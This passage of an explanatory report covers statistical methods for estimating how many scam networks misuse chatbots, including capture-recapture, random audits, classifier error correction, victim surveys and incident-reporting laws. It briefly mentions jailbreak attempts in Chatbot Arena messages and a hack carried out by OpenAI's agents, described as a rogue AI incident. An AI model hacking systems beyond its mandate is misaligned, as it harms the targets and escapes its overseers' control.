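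In the earlier population of 1,000 crude and 1,000 careful cases, two sources that each found 400 crude and 20 careful cases gave an estimate of about 1,100. Suppose a random 5 per cent sample replaces the second source. It contains about 50 crude and 50 careful cases, of which the first source found about 20 crude and one careful. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then 420 × 100 / 21 = 2,000, the true total.

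The first source is still more likely to catch some cases than others, but the formula requires equal capture probabilities on only one of the lists. Random sampling makes the odds ratio 1, so analysts don't have to assume it. This holds only for accounts the auditors could have sampled, so it doesn't cover anyone running a model on their own computer. The auditors also have to inspect every sampled account equally thoroughly, preferably without knowing which ones the provider has flagged.

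### Adding an audit to a list of known cases

Epidemiologists use the term "anchor stream" for a random sample added to an existing list. Robert Lyles and colleagues developed the design for tracking disease in a closed population, such as the patients on a register. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains that they draw the sample at the end of the period, which keeps it "agnostic" of the existing lists. An audit of AI misuse in the middle of the period could lead to bans that prevent later complaints, which would make the complaints depend on the audit.

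Suppose a provider has detected 400 cases by the end of the half-year. A case here is an account, because a provider can draw accounts from its records but can't draw networks it doesn't know about. Auditors inspect a random 5 per cent of the remaining accounts and find 9 more cases. Each of the 9 stands for 20, so the estimate is

*total = known cases + new cases / sampling fraction* = 400 + 9 / 0.05 = 580

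The known cases add no sampling error. The variance is 9 × (1 − 0.05) / 0.05² = 3,420, so the standard error is about 58 and the 95 per cent interval is 465 to 695. With only nine cases, it is better to calculate limits for the count first, as with small overlaps. The Poisson limits for 9 are 4.1 and 17.1, which give a range of about 482 to 742.

The auditors could instead sample 5 per cent of all accounts, including the 400 known cases. They would then expect to find 20 of those cases as well as the 9 new ones, and could estimate the total in three ways.

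| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 29 / 0.05 | 580 | 105 |
| Lincoln-Petersen | 400 × 29 / 20 | 580 | 65 |
| Known cases plus scaled-up new ones | 400 + 9 / 0.05 | 580 | 58 |

The last method is the most precise because it estimates only the part that the provider doesn't know. (Inspecting the 20 known cases is still worthwhile, since it shows how many of the provider's records are false.)

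*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) tests the idea on a simulated population of 500 people, 100 of them ill. Of the 157 who volunteered for testing, 51 were ill, and applying their rate to everyone gives an estimate of 162 cases. A random sample of 50 people gives an estimate of 110. The two sources can also be combined. Of the 39 people in the random sample who had not volunteered, 6 were ill. Applying that rate to all 343 non-volunteers gives about 53 cases, and adding the 51 found among volunteers brings the total to about 104.

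*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* applies the design to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers read the medical records of 200 patients drawn at random and found 31 recurrences, 19 of which the hospitals had not reported. The combined estimate is 161.5 recurrences, with an interval from 130 to 204, which implies the hospitals had reported about 40 per cent of them. The random sample alone gives almost the same estimate with a wider interval, 113 to 206, and Chapman's formula gives an interval from 120 to 263.

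To estimate the number of networks from a sample of accounts, auditors also need to find out how many accounts each sampled network has. A network with ten accounts has a 40 per cent chance of having at least one in a 5 per cent sample, so it should count as 2.5 networks rather than 20. The auditors will probably miss some of a network's accounts.

### The cost of rarity

If 180 of the provider's 1.8 million remaining accounts are undetected cases, the rate is one in 10,000. Auditing 5 per cent of those accounts means inspecting 90,000 to find about nine cases.

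An audit of 100,000 accounts would find ten cases on average, but could easily find 6 or 15 by chance. After finding ten, the auditors could conclude only that the rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per 10,000. The precision depends on the number of cases they find. For a margin of 20 per cent either way, they need about 96 cases, which means auditing nearly a million accounts. A margin of 10 per cent would take about 3.8 million accounts, twice as many as this provider has.

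An audit that finds no cases in a sample of *n* accounts still puts an upper limit on the rate of misuse. The 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of finding no cases is about *e*^−3, or 5 per cent. A sample of 100,000 with no cases therefore limits the rate to 3 in 100,000, which would still allow 54 cases among the 1.8 million accounts.

*Sampling for malaria molecular surveillance* calculates how many samples researchers need for an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one copy of a rare mutation. They need 161 if 1 per cent of the population carries it. If one account in 10,000 is involved in misuse, an audit would need to sample about 16,100 accounts for the same chance of finding one, and one audit in five would still find none.

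### Inspecting suspicious accounts more heavily

Auditors can find more cases for the same effort if they inspect a larger share of the suspicious accounts than of the rest and correct for this afterwards. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) lists such disproportionate sampling among the standard methods. Suppose the provider's software marks 18,000 of the 1.8 million accounts as suspicious, and these contain 120 of the 180 undetected cases. Suppose also that the auditors can inspect 90,000 accounts.

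| | Same share of all accounts | All suspicious accounts first |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious accounts inspected | 900 of 18,000 | 18,000 of 18,000 |
| Other accounts inspected | 89,100 of 1,782,000 | 72,000 of 1,782,000 |
| Cases found, on average | 9 | 122 |
| Standard error of the total | 58 | 38 |

The second plan finds almost 14 times as many cases, but the standard error falls by only about a third. All of the remaining error comes from the low-suspicion accounts, where the auditors find two or three cases and each one counts as about 25. If they find two, the estimate is 570, with a range from about 526 to 699.

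If the auditors skipped those accounts, they would report 520 cases with no sampling error, which would be 60 too few. *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings* describes the same mistake in medicine. Some studies fully assessed only the children who had screened positive and assumed that none of the others had the disorder, so their estimates were too low whenever the screening missed a child who had it. Better studies also assessed a random subsample of the children who had screened negative.

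The image-sharing company Pinterest has run audits of this kind every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest samples each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then divides the item's contribution to the estimate by that probability. Every item can be selected, however low its score. The share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

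Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-score violations carried very large weights. Making the score much less accurate widened the interval by only 63 per cent, and the estimate stayed within 0.3 per cent of the truth on average. Comparing two detection systems, by contrast, can give a biased estimate if they share a blind spot.

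### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

People can't read 90,000 accounts every half-year at a reasonable cost, so a classifier usually does most of the work. Pinterest uses a large language model (LLM) to label its samples. Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless accounts it leaves alone. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that uses both:

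*prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

If the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and it flags 0.5 per cent of a random sample, the estimated prevalence of misuse depends almost entirely on the classifier's specificity.

| Specificity | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63% |
| 99.9% | 0.50% |
| 99.6% | 0.13% |
| 99.5% | 0% |
| 99.4% | −0.13% |

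At a specificity of 99.5 per cent, false alarms alone account for everything the classifier flagged. Prevalence can't be negative, so the figure in the last row means that either the specificity estimate is wrong or the sample was unrepresentative by chance. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 in the third row only raises the estimated prevalence from 0.13 to 0.17 per cent.

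To tell a specificity of 99.6 per cent from one of 99.5, people have to check the classifier's decisions on a very large number of harmless accounts. With 16,000 accounts, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty as well as the usual sampling error. By their variance formula, the interval for the third row would run from almost zero to 0.25 per cent, however many accounts the classifier had labelled. They also show that uncorrected figures are too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high, so uncorrected figures for rare misuse will nearly always be too high.

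The correction can be large even for common problems. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a language model to 2,977 British police logs. The model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8 per cent of them. Correcting for errors found by human reviewers lowered the figure to 5.0 per cent (interval 3.7 to 6.5).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so the result becomes unstable when that number is near zero, meaning that the judge does little better than guessing. A subtler failure comes from measuring a judge's error rates on one set of material and reusing them on another. Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions, and for one judge the divisor was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's.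 Reusing one model's error rates for the other gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction.

The same could happen with a trend in misuse. Suppose true prevalence rises from 0.13 to 0.20 per cent between two half-years, while the classifier's specificity improves from 99.6 to 99.7 per cent. The share of accounts it flags would then fall from 0.50 to 0.46 per cent. Anyone still using the old specificity would report a fall in prevalence from 0.13 to 0.07 per cent.

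Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the instability by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges, which they estimate from a small set of human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, or 30 per cent in a version that grouped items by the judge's confidence, but added some bias. It probably wouldn't help much with rare misuse, where a specificity range only 0.1 percentage points wide can determine whether the estimate shows any misuse at all. It is safer to have people label a fresh random subsample in every period, as Dobi and colleagues do. They draw the subsample with the same probabilities as the main sample.

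### Two detectors on the same conversations

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, show how much false alarms can distort an overlap. They ran two detectors on 1.5 million user messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, to find hostility and pressure directed at the models. Such behavior only partly coincides with misuse, although it includes "jailbreaks", attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

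One detector used a list of phrases, and the other used the harassment and hate flags from OpenAI's moderation software. The two detectors agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Zeng and colleagues then used an LLM to judge samples of the flagged messages.

| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged genuine | Genuine messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | about 11,260 |
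| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | about 1,130 |
| Moderation software only | 13,244 | 8.1% | about 1,070 |

Flagged messages make up 3.0 per cent of all messages, and those that are genuine misuse make up 0.90 per cent. Applying the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the raw counts gives an estimate of about 162,000 messages, or 10.8 per cent, while the corrected counts give about 24,000, or 1.6 per cent. Neither estimate is reliable, because the detectors look for different things, but false alarms alone made the first nearly seven times as large as the second.

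Zeng and colleagues also checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, even under the moderation software's other categories, and found four missed cases, or 14 per cent (interval 5.5 to 30.6 per cent). If those 29 are typical of unflagged messages, then even at the lower limit the detectors missed about 78,000 messages, more than the roughly 74,000 they flagged under this broader definition. A larger random sample of unflagged messages would have been more informative than a third detector.

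### What auditors can see

The judge in that study had to decide what users meant, and counted a message as genuine only if the user was being hostile in their own voice, which excluded quotations, fiction and translation requests. The phrase list had flagged 76 messages as identity hate, of which one was genuine, and 74 as jailbreaks, of which 61 were genuine.

Fraud is harder to judge. A request for a convincing message from a bank could come from a scammer, a novelist or a company training its staff to recognise scams. The invented example also counts a network as a case only if it used the chatbot's output on a target, and chat logs often don't show what a user did next. The auditors can at least report how much their estimate depends on doubtful accounts. If they found 9 clear cases and 6 doubtful ones, their estimate would be 580 without the doubtful ones and 700 with them.

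Privacy is the other main obstacle. At a misuse rate of one in 10,000, nearly everyone whose conversations an auditor reads has done nothing wrong. A provider may also have deleted some logs or promised certain customers that nobody will read theirs. The estimate then covers only the accounts auditors can open, and misusers have a reason to prefer the others. Pinterest limits the intrusion by sampling content without user identities and by never using the labels to punish anyone. Sampling this way would be harder for AI misuse, because a single message often looks harmless without the rest of the account.

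Researchers can get logs without the provider's help by asking users to donate them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) examined how people used ChatGPT while doing paid online studies. Of 767 weekly users who had donated their chat histories for earlier research, 425 also shared records of their paid work, and 408 had usable data. Donation is better suited to behaviour that people don't mind revealing than to misuse such as scams, since few scammers will volunteer their chat histories.

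### Surveys of victims

A random survey of the public can find misuse that appears in no provider's logs. Asking people about their own misuse is unlikely to work, because people who misuse AI may lie and are rare. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) screened 3,270 people in Britain to get a sample of 906 regular users. If one user in 10,000 ran scams, a sample of that size would contain 0.09 scammers on average. Victims are much easier to find, since a single scam network can have thousands.

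A victim survey can also work as an anchor stream for complaints. If it finds 100 victims and 14 of them complained, complaints cover about 14 per cent of victims, and dividing the number of complainants by 0.14 gives an estimate of the total number of victims. Measuring this rate separately for AI-enabled fraud would be better than using the Consumer Federation of America's single multiplier of 7.1.

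Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, used victim surveys to estimate the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including online fraud. Their total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They preferred surveys to complaints because estimates of reporting rates are mostly between 10 and 18 per cent. The total has three parts:

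- About $200 billion in losses and recovery costs for organisations, from a random survey of 2,180 British businesses. In that survey 43 per cent reported a breach or attack, 16 per cent of those suffered a negative outcome, and the worst incident cost those businesses £8,260 on average.
- About $200 billion in losses for individuals, from a survey of roughly 10,000 American adults in 2020. The average loss to six kinds of crime was $49 per adult.
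- About $100 billion for defence, from market research on security spending.

Random sampling supports only the British and American figures. To produce a global estimate from them, Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that a business's incidents cost three times as much in total as its worst one, and that losses are proportional to the size of a country's economy. To account for crimes that the American survey left out, they also assumed that the six it covered make up 30 per cent of cybercrime against individuals, the share among complaints to the FBI in 2019. By 2024 that share was 14 per cent. Using the newer share would raise estimated individual losses by more than $200 billion, to about $440 billion, though the total would still be inside their interval.

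Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that such data can't reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. A 20 per cent rise would add $100 billion, far less than the uncertainty in the total. Repeating the same survey every year would help, because most of the scaling assumptions would cancel out when comparing years. But a few huge losses can dominate an average. The British survey had cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so including or missing one giant employer could shift the average enough to look like a trend.

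False answers are a further problem when the event is rare. *Validation of an obstetric fistula screening questionnaire* tested a survey question about a childbirth injury and found that 50 in 1,000 women without the injury answered yes. National surveys in 19 countries had found rates of only 1 to 40 per 1,000, so correcting for false positives made every rate negative. The false-positive rate must have been lower in the national surveys than in the test, or far more women would have answered yes. A survey about AI scams would need to measure false answers among people like its own respondents.

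Some victims do know that AI was involved. A child who has seen a sexual deepfake of themselves, for example, can usually tell that it is fake. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports on a study in 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The true number is probably higher, because children who never learn of such images can't report them.

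Many fraud victims have no such clue, so even a survey that counts them accurately may reveal little about AI's part in the fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for evidence on the offenders' side instead, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in how many workers scam operations employ.

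## What an estimate of AI misuse would require

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a multiple-systems estimate of AI misuse, although overlapping records exist. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for failures and attacks involving AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They found 602 candidate events and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They declined to use the duplicates to estimate the number of undisclosed events, because the sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random. Multiple-systems estimation doesn't strictly require random samples, but their caution was sensible because press reports, company advisories and incident databases often repeat one another.

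The closest test of the method on AI records is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an agent's actions were missing from all of them. The records were missing because equipment failed, not because anyone tried to hide them. The true number was also known, which is never the case for misuse.

### Counting the actions that no log recorded

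An action in this study is a tool call that changes something in the agent's environment or sends data out. Theodoro recorded AI models working through queues of tickets, then had two programs replay the sessions. A central program kept a complete ledger of the actions, which the estimator never saw. Three incomplete logs covered the same actions:

- reports that each program sent out about its own calls
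- the access logs of the servers that received the calls
- the end state, meaning the contents of the environment and its outgoing messages after the run

The program reports and the access logs, together called the activity logs, each passed through a relay. In the main experiment, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same time for 15 to 45 seconds of a two-minute run, so both logs lost records from the same period. The end state, by contrast, doesn't show actions that later actions overwrote or undid, which made up about two-fifths of all actions.

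The same outage affects both activity logs, so the estimator treats them as a single list and applies the Lincoln-Petersen formula to that list and the end state. The total counts from 277 runs illustrate the method.

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In an activity log | 46,294 | 30,323 |
| In neither activity log | 9,223 | 6,252 (from the ledger) |

The formula gives 30,323 × 9,223 / 46,294, or about 6,041 missing actions, close to the true count of 6,252. It worked because the two lists were almost independent. The end state showed 59.6 per cent of the actions absent from both activity logs and 60.4 per cent of the others.

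Each run had about 330 actions, of which about 23 were in no log, and the estimate was typically off by four. The 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, most of which occurred when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or was on battery power. Counting all 23 excluded runs as failures gives 269 of 300, or 89.7 per cent, which isn't enough to show that the method met the 90 per cent standard Theodoro had set in advance.

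Without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. Both activity logs had lost the same actions, so their large overlap made them look almost complete. Two AI providers that use similar detection software could likewise miss the same misuse, which would make their records look more complete than they are.

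Theodoro also tried intervals that allow the odds ratio between the two lists to vary from 1 up to a stated limit.

| Upper limit on the odds ratio | Runs in which the interval contained the true number | Average width (actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 of 277 | 23.9 |
| 1.25 | 263 of 277 | 32.1 |
| 1.5 | 271 of 277 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 271 of 277 | 56.6 |

The original interval had an average width of 32.6, so it did slightly better than the bounded one of about the same width. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 made the intervals wider without fixing any of the six remaining failures. Four of those intervals were already too high. In the other two runs the estimated number of missing actions was zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a larger odds ratio.

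A limit of 1.5 was enough in most runs because the lists were close to independent. In half of the runs, the odds ratio that would have made the estimate exactly right was between about 0.83 and 1.29. Theodoro could calculate these odds ratios from the ledger, and chose the limits after seeing the results. An analyst counting scam networks has no ledger, so they would have to defend the limit by argument.

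### Failures that gave no warning

Four earlier experiments started from complete logs, and Theodoro simulated the loss of records. The estimator was a log-linear model of three logs, with interactions chosen by BIC.

| Problem | Intervals containing the true number | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact matching, customer and order tickets | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Inexact matching, infrastructure tickets | 40.1% | 94.6% |
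| A batch tool whose separate actions no log listed | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| One-fifth more loss among actions that the end state can't show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

The inexact matching paired records of actions that had the same effect, so it sometimes treated two different actions as one. The batch tool let the agent run many operations in a single call. The agent used it for 86 per cent of its actions, but the activity logs had only one entry for each call.

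The fourth row is the most worrying for estimates of misuse. The estimator assumes that the end state shows the same share of the actions the other logs lost as of the actions they kept. When the logs were slightly more likely to lose actions that were also invisible in the end state, the estimates were wrong but the intervals barely widened, and nothing in the output would have alerted an analyst.

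Loss in blocks is easier to correct. An interval that treats 12 records lost together as 12 separate pieces of evidence is too narrow. Widening it to reflect how much the sessions differed restored the success rate to 95.2 per cent, but made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide. The main experiment used the wider interval from the start.

### Six conditions, tested on one rig

Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only under six conditions. Checking them requires examining how the logs work, because the estimate itself doesn't show whether they hold.

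1. No complete count is available. If a trusted counter numbers every action, its last number is the answer.
2. Analysts can match records exactly.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it took, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One source is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is from the activity logs.
5. That source is as likely to show the actions that the other logs lost together as it is to show the rest.
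6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

The evidence for these conditions comes from one experimental rig with one pattern of outages. The main experiment met all six together, so it can't show how much each one matters. Its runs were also not fully independent tests, because they drew on the same 216 recorded sessions. Theodoro chose the mix of tasks so that the end state would miss about two-fifths of the actions.

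A wrong odds ratio would also have had less effect in the rig because only 7 per cent of the actions were missing from every log. If the true odds ratio had been 1 and an analyst had used 3, the estimated total would have been about 13 per cent too high. In the three-list example of scam networks, the same mistake would more than double the estimated total because most of the population is hidden.

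### Defining the case and choosing the lists

Suppose a public body wants to know how many scam networks used chatbots between January and June. Mengesha and colleagues recommend building such a question from four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. The public body could then ask, "Among groups that run online scams and have accounts with the participating AI providers, how many used a chatbot's output on at least one target between 1 January and 30 June?"

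Under the definition above, the Cambodian operation that OpenAI described in July 2026 is one case, even though it ran four types of scam. Members used ChatGPT to translate their conversations with targets, so the chat records also show that the output reached them. The public body should write down its rule for grouping accounts and complaints into networks before anyone compares the lists.

The next step is to combine sources that are likely to miss the same cases, as Theodoro did with the activity logs. All participating providers would form one list, because they use similar detection methods and exchange signals. Complaints and news reports would form the other, because each can prompt the other. In the three-list example, the provider's list has 400 networks and the combined list of complaints and news reports has 230, of which 50 appear on both. The estimate is 400 × 230 / 50 = 1,840.

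AI providers would have to supply their internal records, because their public reports describe selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. It devotes only about four pages to scams and fraud.

Another shortcut is to treat each type of source cited in a single incident database as a separate list. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this with a database of migrant deaths, but acknowledges that the source types are not independently operating lists. One team collected all the reports, and it may not have recorded every source for each death. Similarly, once the editors of an AI incident database have one good article on a scam, they have little reason to look for every other source that recorded it.

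Another problem is that most complaints don't show whether the scammers used a chatbot. After June, the providers could search their records for the websites, phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallets that appear in complaints and news reports. A match would show that a network had used a chatbot, even if the provider hadn't noticed at the time. Suppose complaints and news reports name 1,000 networks, and only the 230 in the example used a chatbot. Leaving the other 770 on the list would raise the estimate from 1,840 to 8,000.

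Such a search would miss some networks, and it would probably miss more of those that the provider had never detected, because nobody has investigated their accounts. If it found only half of the 180 undetected networks on the outside list, that list would shrink to 140 and the estimate to 1,120. The team should test the search on networks whose chatbot use is known from other evidence, such as devices seized by police.

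### Recording leads and matching networks

For each network, every source would record what first drew its attention and when. Providers would add the dates of any ban and of the network's last known activity. Every source would also record whom it told about the network and the date. The public body could then recognise referrals such as WhatsApp's tip to OpenAI about the Cambodian operation.

This information can change the result a lot. Suppose that 20 of the 50 shared networks came to the provider as tips from complaints offices or reporters. Setting those 20 aside leaves lists of 380 and 210 with 30 in common, which gives an estimate of 2,660 networks. Adding the 20 back makes 2,680, compared with 1,840 if the analyst didn't know about the tips. Sources should not hold back tips to keep the lists independent, because that would let scams continue. They only need to record what each had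 found before it received a tip.

A small trusted team would match the full records, using private matching only for providers that can't release theirs. Matching networks by their methods would repeat the mistake in Theodoro's experiment, because unrelated groups use the same romance scripts and ready-made websites. The team should generally require a shared wallet, bank account, phone number or similar identifier before linking two networks. A person should also review each proposed link, as a curator did for Kumar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues also recorded every decision to merge two candidates, which lets other researchers check the count.

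The team could make separate estimates for groups of similar networks, or strata, but 50 matches would support only two or three groups. Five language groups would average only ten matches each. Grouping by the language scammers use with their targets is still better than grouping by type of scam, because chat records and complaints both usually show the language, and one network can run several types of scam.

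### Auditing the assumption

A random audit of the provider's remaining accounts at the end of June could test the independence assumption. Of the 400 networks that the provider detected, 50 (12.5 per cent) also appear in complaints or news reports. If the lists are independent, about 12.5 per cent of the networks that the provider missed should appear there too. If the odds ratio between the lists is 3, only about 4.5 per cent of the missed networks should appear in complaints or news reports.

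Nine missed networks would be too few to tell these apart, because at most about one would be on the outside list in either case. With 100, the expected numbers would be about 12 and 5, which would be useful evidence. But at one case in 10,000 accounts, finding 100 would take at least a million random inspections, unless the auditors sampled suspicious accounts more heavily. An audit that large could also estimate the total by itself, at least for networks with accounts that auditors can inspect.

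### Fixing the model in advance

The public body should publish the formula, the matching rules and the limits on the odds ratio before anyone links the records. Otherwise an analyst could try several models and keep the one whose total looks most reasonable. Theodoro published this kind of plan before the main experiment and predicted that the method would miss its target.

In that experiment, the model fixed in advance succeeded in 269 of 277 runs. A model chosen by BIC succeeded in 262 runs when its interval was widened in the same way to allow for blocks, and in 237 when it was not. Widening the interval therefore mattered more than fixing the model, at least when the main alternative was an automatic rule. Fixing the model probably helps more when people choose among models themselves and have a stake in the answer.

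For scam networks, the main model would be the two-list formula, with complaints and news reports combined into one list. The plan should also include an analysis, such as the model by Schaller and colleagues, that allows for bans ending cases early. The limits on the odds ratio could be 0.5 and 3, to allow for both early bans and careless networks that are easy to find through every source. Specialists who know how the lists work would have to agree on the actual limits, preferably before seeing the overlap.

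### Reporting four separate results

The published result should keep what the sources saw apart from what the model adds. With the invented data, it would look like this:

| Result | Networks |
|---|---|
| Seen by at least one source | 580 |
| Central estimate, if the two lists are independent | 1,840 |
| Range if the odds ratio is between 0.5 and 3 | 1,210–4,360 |
| Outside the reach of the lists | Not estimated |

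The last row covers networks that run a model on their own computers, use only providers that did not take part, or have no chance of appearing in complaints or the news. The upper figure of 4,360 is not a maximum for all chatbot-assisted scams.

The range in the third row also leaves out sampling error. For the central estimate, Chapman's formula gives an interval of about 1,410 to 2,220. If detections came in blocks and the interval had to be 2.5 times as wide, it would run from about 800 to 2,830. A newspaper would probably quote 1,840, so the report should put the range beside that figure wherever it appears.

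### Which conditions would probably fail

Scam networks would clearly meet two of Theodoro's six conditions, and the others are doubtful or likely to fail.

| Condition | Situation for scam networks | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No complete count is available | Nobody registers scam networks | Yes |
| Records can be matched exactly | Chat records and complaints share few identifiers | Probably not |
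| At least two lists can record every case separately | Some victims never notice the scam, and one news story about a raid may cover several networks | Only in part |
| One source is of a different kind | Chat records show use, while complaints show harm | Yes |
| That source is as likely to show the missed cases as the rest | Careful networks avoid detection and complaints, while bans prevent complaints | Probably not |
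| The interval allows for losses in blocks | A provider may find or miss many networks together when it changes its software | Only with enough separate blocks |

The estimate would be most wrong if the assumption of equal visibility failed. Theodoro simulated a similar problem by giving each session its own rate of loss across all three logs, much as a careful network is hard for every source to detect. The intervals contained the true number only 43 per cent of the time for customer and order tickets, and widening them for blocks raised this only to about 50 per cent. The range of odds ratios is meant to allow for unequal visibility, but it does so only if its limits are wide enough.

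Hand-checking samples can reduce matching errors. Allowing for differences between blocks requires enough blocks to measure those differences, and a provider might change its detection software only two or three times in six months. Treating each week as a block would give 26, but weeks that share the same software are not really separate blocks.

Restricting the population to networks that could appear on more than one list would help with the third condition. But it would leave out the networks whose victims notice nothing, which may be the ones policymakers most want to know about.

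### Who could hold the data

The body that links the records would need names, account details and bank information from competing companies and from victims. The FBI already holds many complaints, but it also investigates crimes, so a provider might hesitate to give it a full list of suspected networks, including weak suspicions the provider hasn't acted on. Any lead the FBI passed on during the study would also create a new referral.

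Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at incident reporting in nine American industries. Aviation has the arrangement closest to what this study needs. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

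A statistical office or research institute could play NASA's part for AI misuse, but it would have to link the records before removing the identifying details. It would also need the legal right to hold them and a rule against using them for enforcement. (Sources could still send tips to the police through their usual channels.)

Companies may not join, however. Wei and Heim describe a similar system for American railways that only 23 of 800 companies joined. They doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Fear of liability is another common reason not to report. In one survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. An AI provider would probably want the same protection, because its reports would contain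 evidence that criminals had used its product.

### What the reporting laws would add

Existing laws would add little to either list. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

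A scam network would almost never qualify under the law's definition. Even a single network responsible for all the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 complaints would have fallen short of $1 billion. The law does mention theft by false pretences, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people run the scam networks in this example. The definition is narrow for other kinds of incident too. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), it did not cover a hack by OpenAI's agents.

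Researchers would also have trouble getting the reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first annual report on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but a yearly summary won't let anyone match individual cases. New York and Illinois have also passed laws with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues note that New York's takes effect in 2027 and, like California's, covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

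Under the European Union's AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. A serious case of fraud might produce a report, but most scam networks probably wouldn't.

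China's rules come closer to covering ordinary misuse. According to Wei and Heim, a 2023 regulation requires AI companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The government could in principle build a provider list from the companies' reports, but it would still have to group the content into networks.

A broader reporting duty on providers could make the existing provider list more complete and more consistent across companies, especially if each report had to include the origin and date of the lead. It would not supply a new list, because providers would be reporting cases they had already detected. Reports from people outside the providers are more useful for measuring the overlap between lists. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and the EU's duty on deployers covers organisations that use an AI system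 without having built it. For scam networks, the equivalent would be a duty on banks or messaging companies to report the accounts that scammers use, with enough detail to match them to a provider's records.
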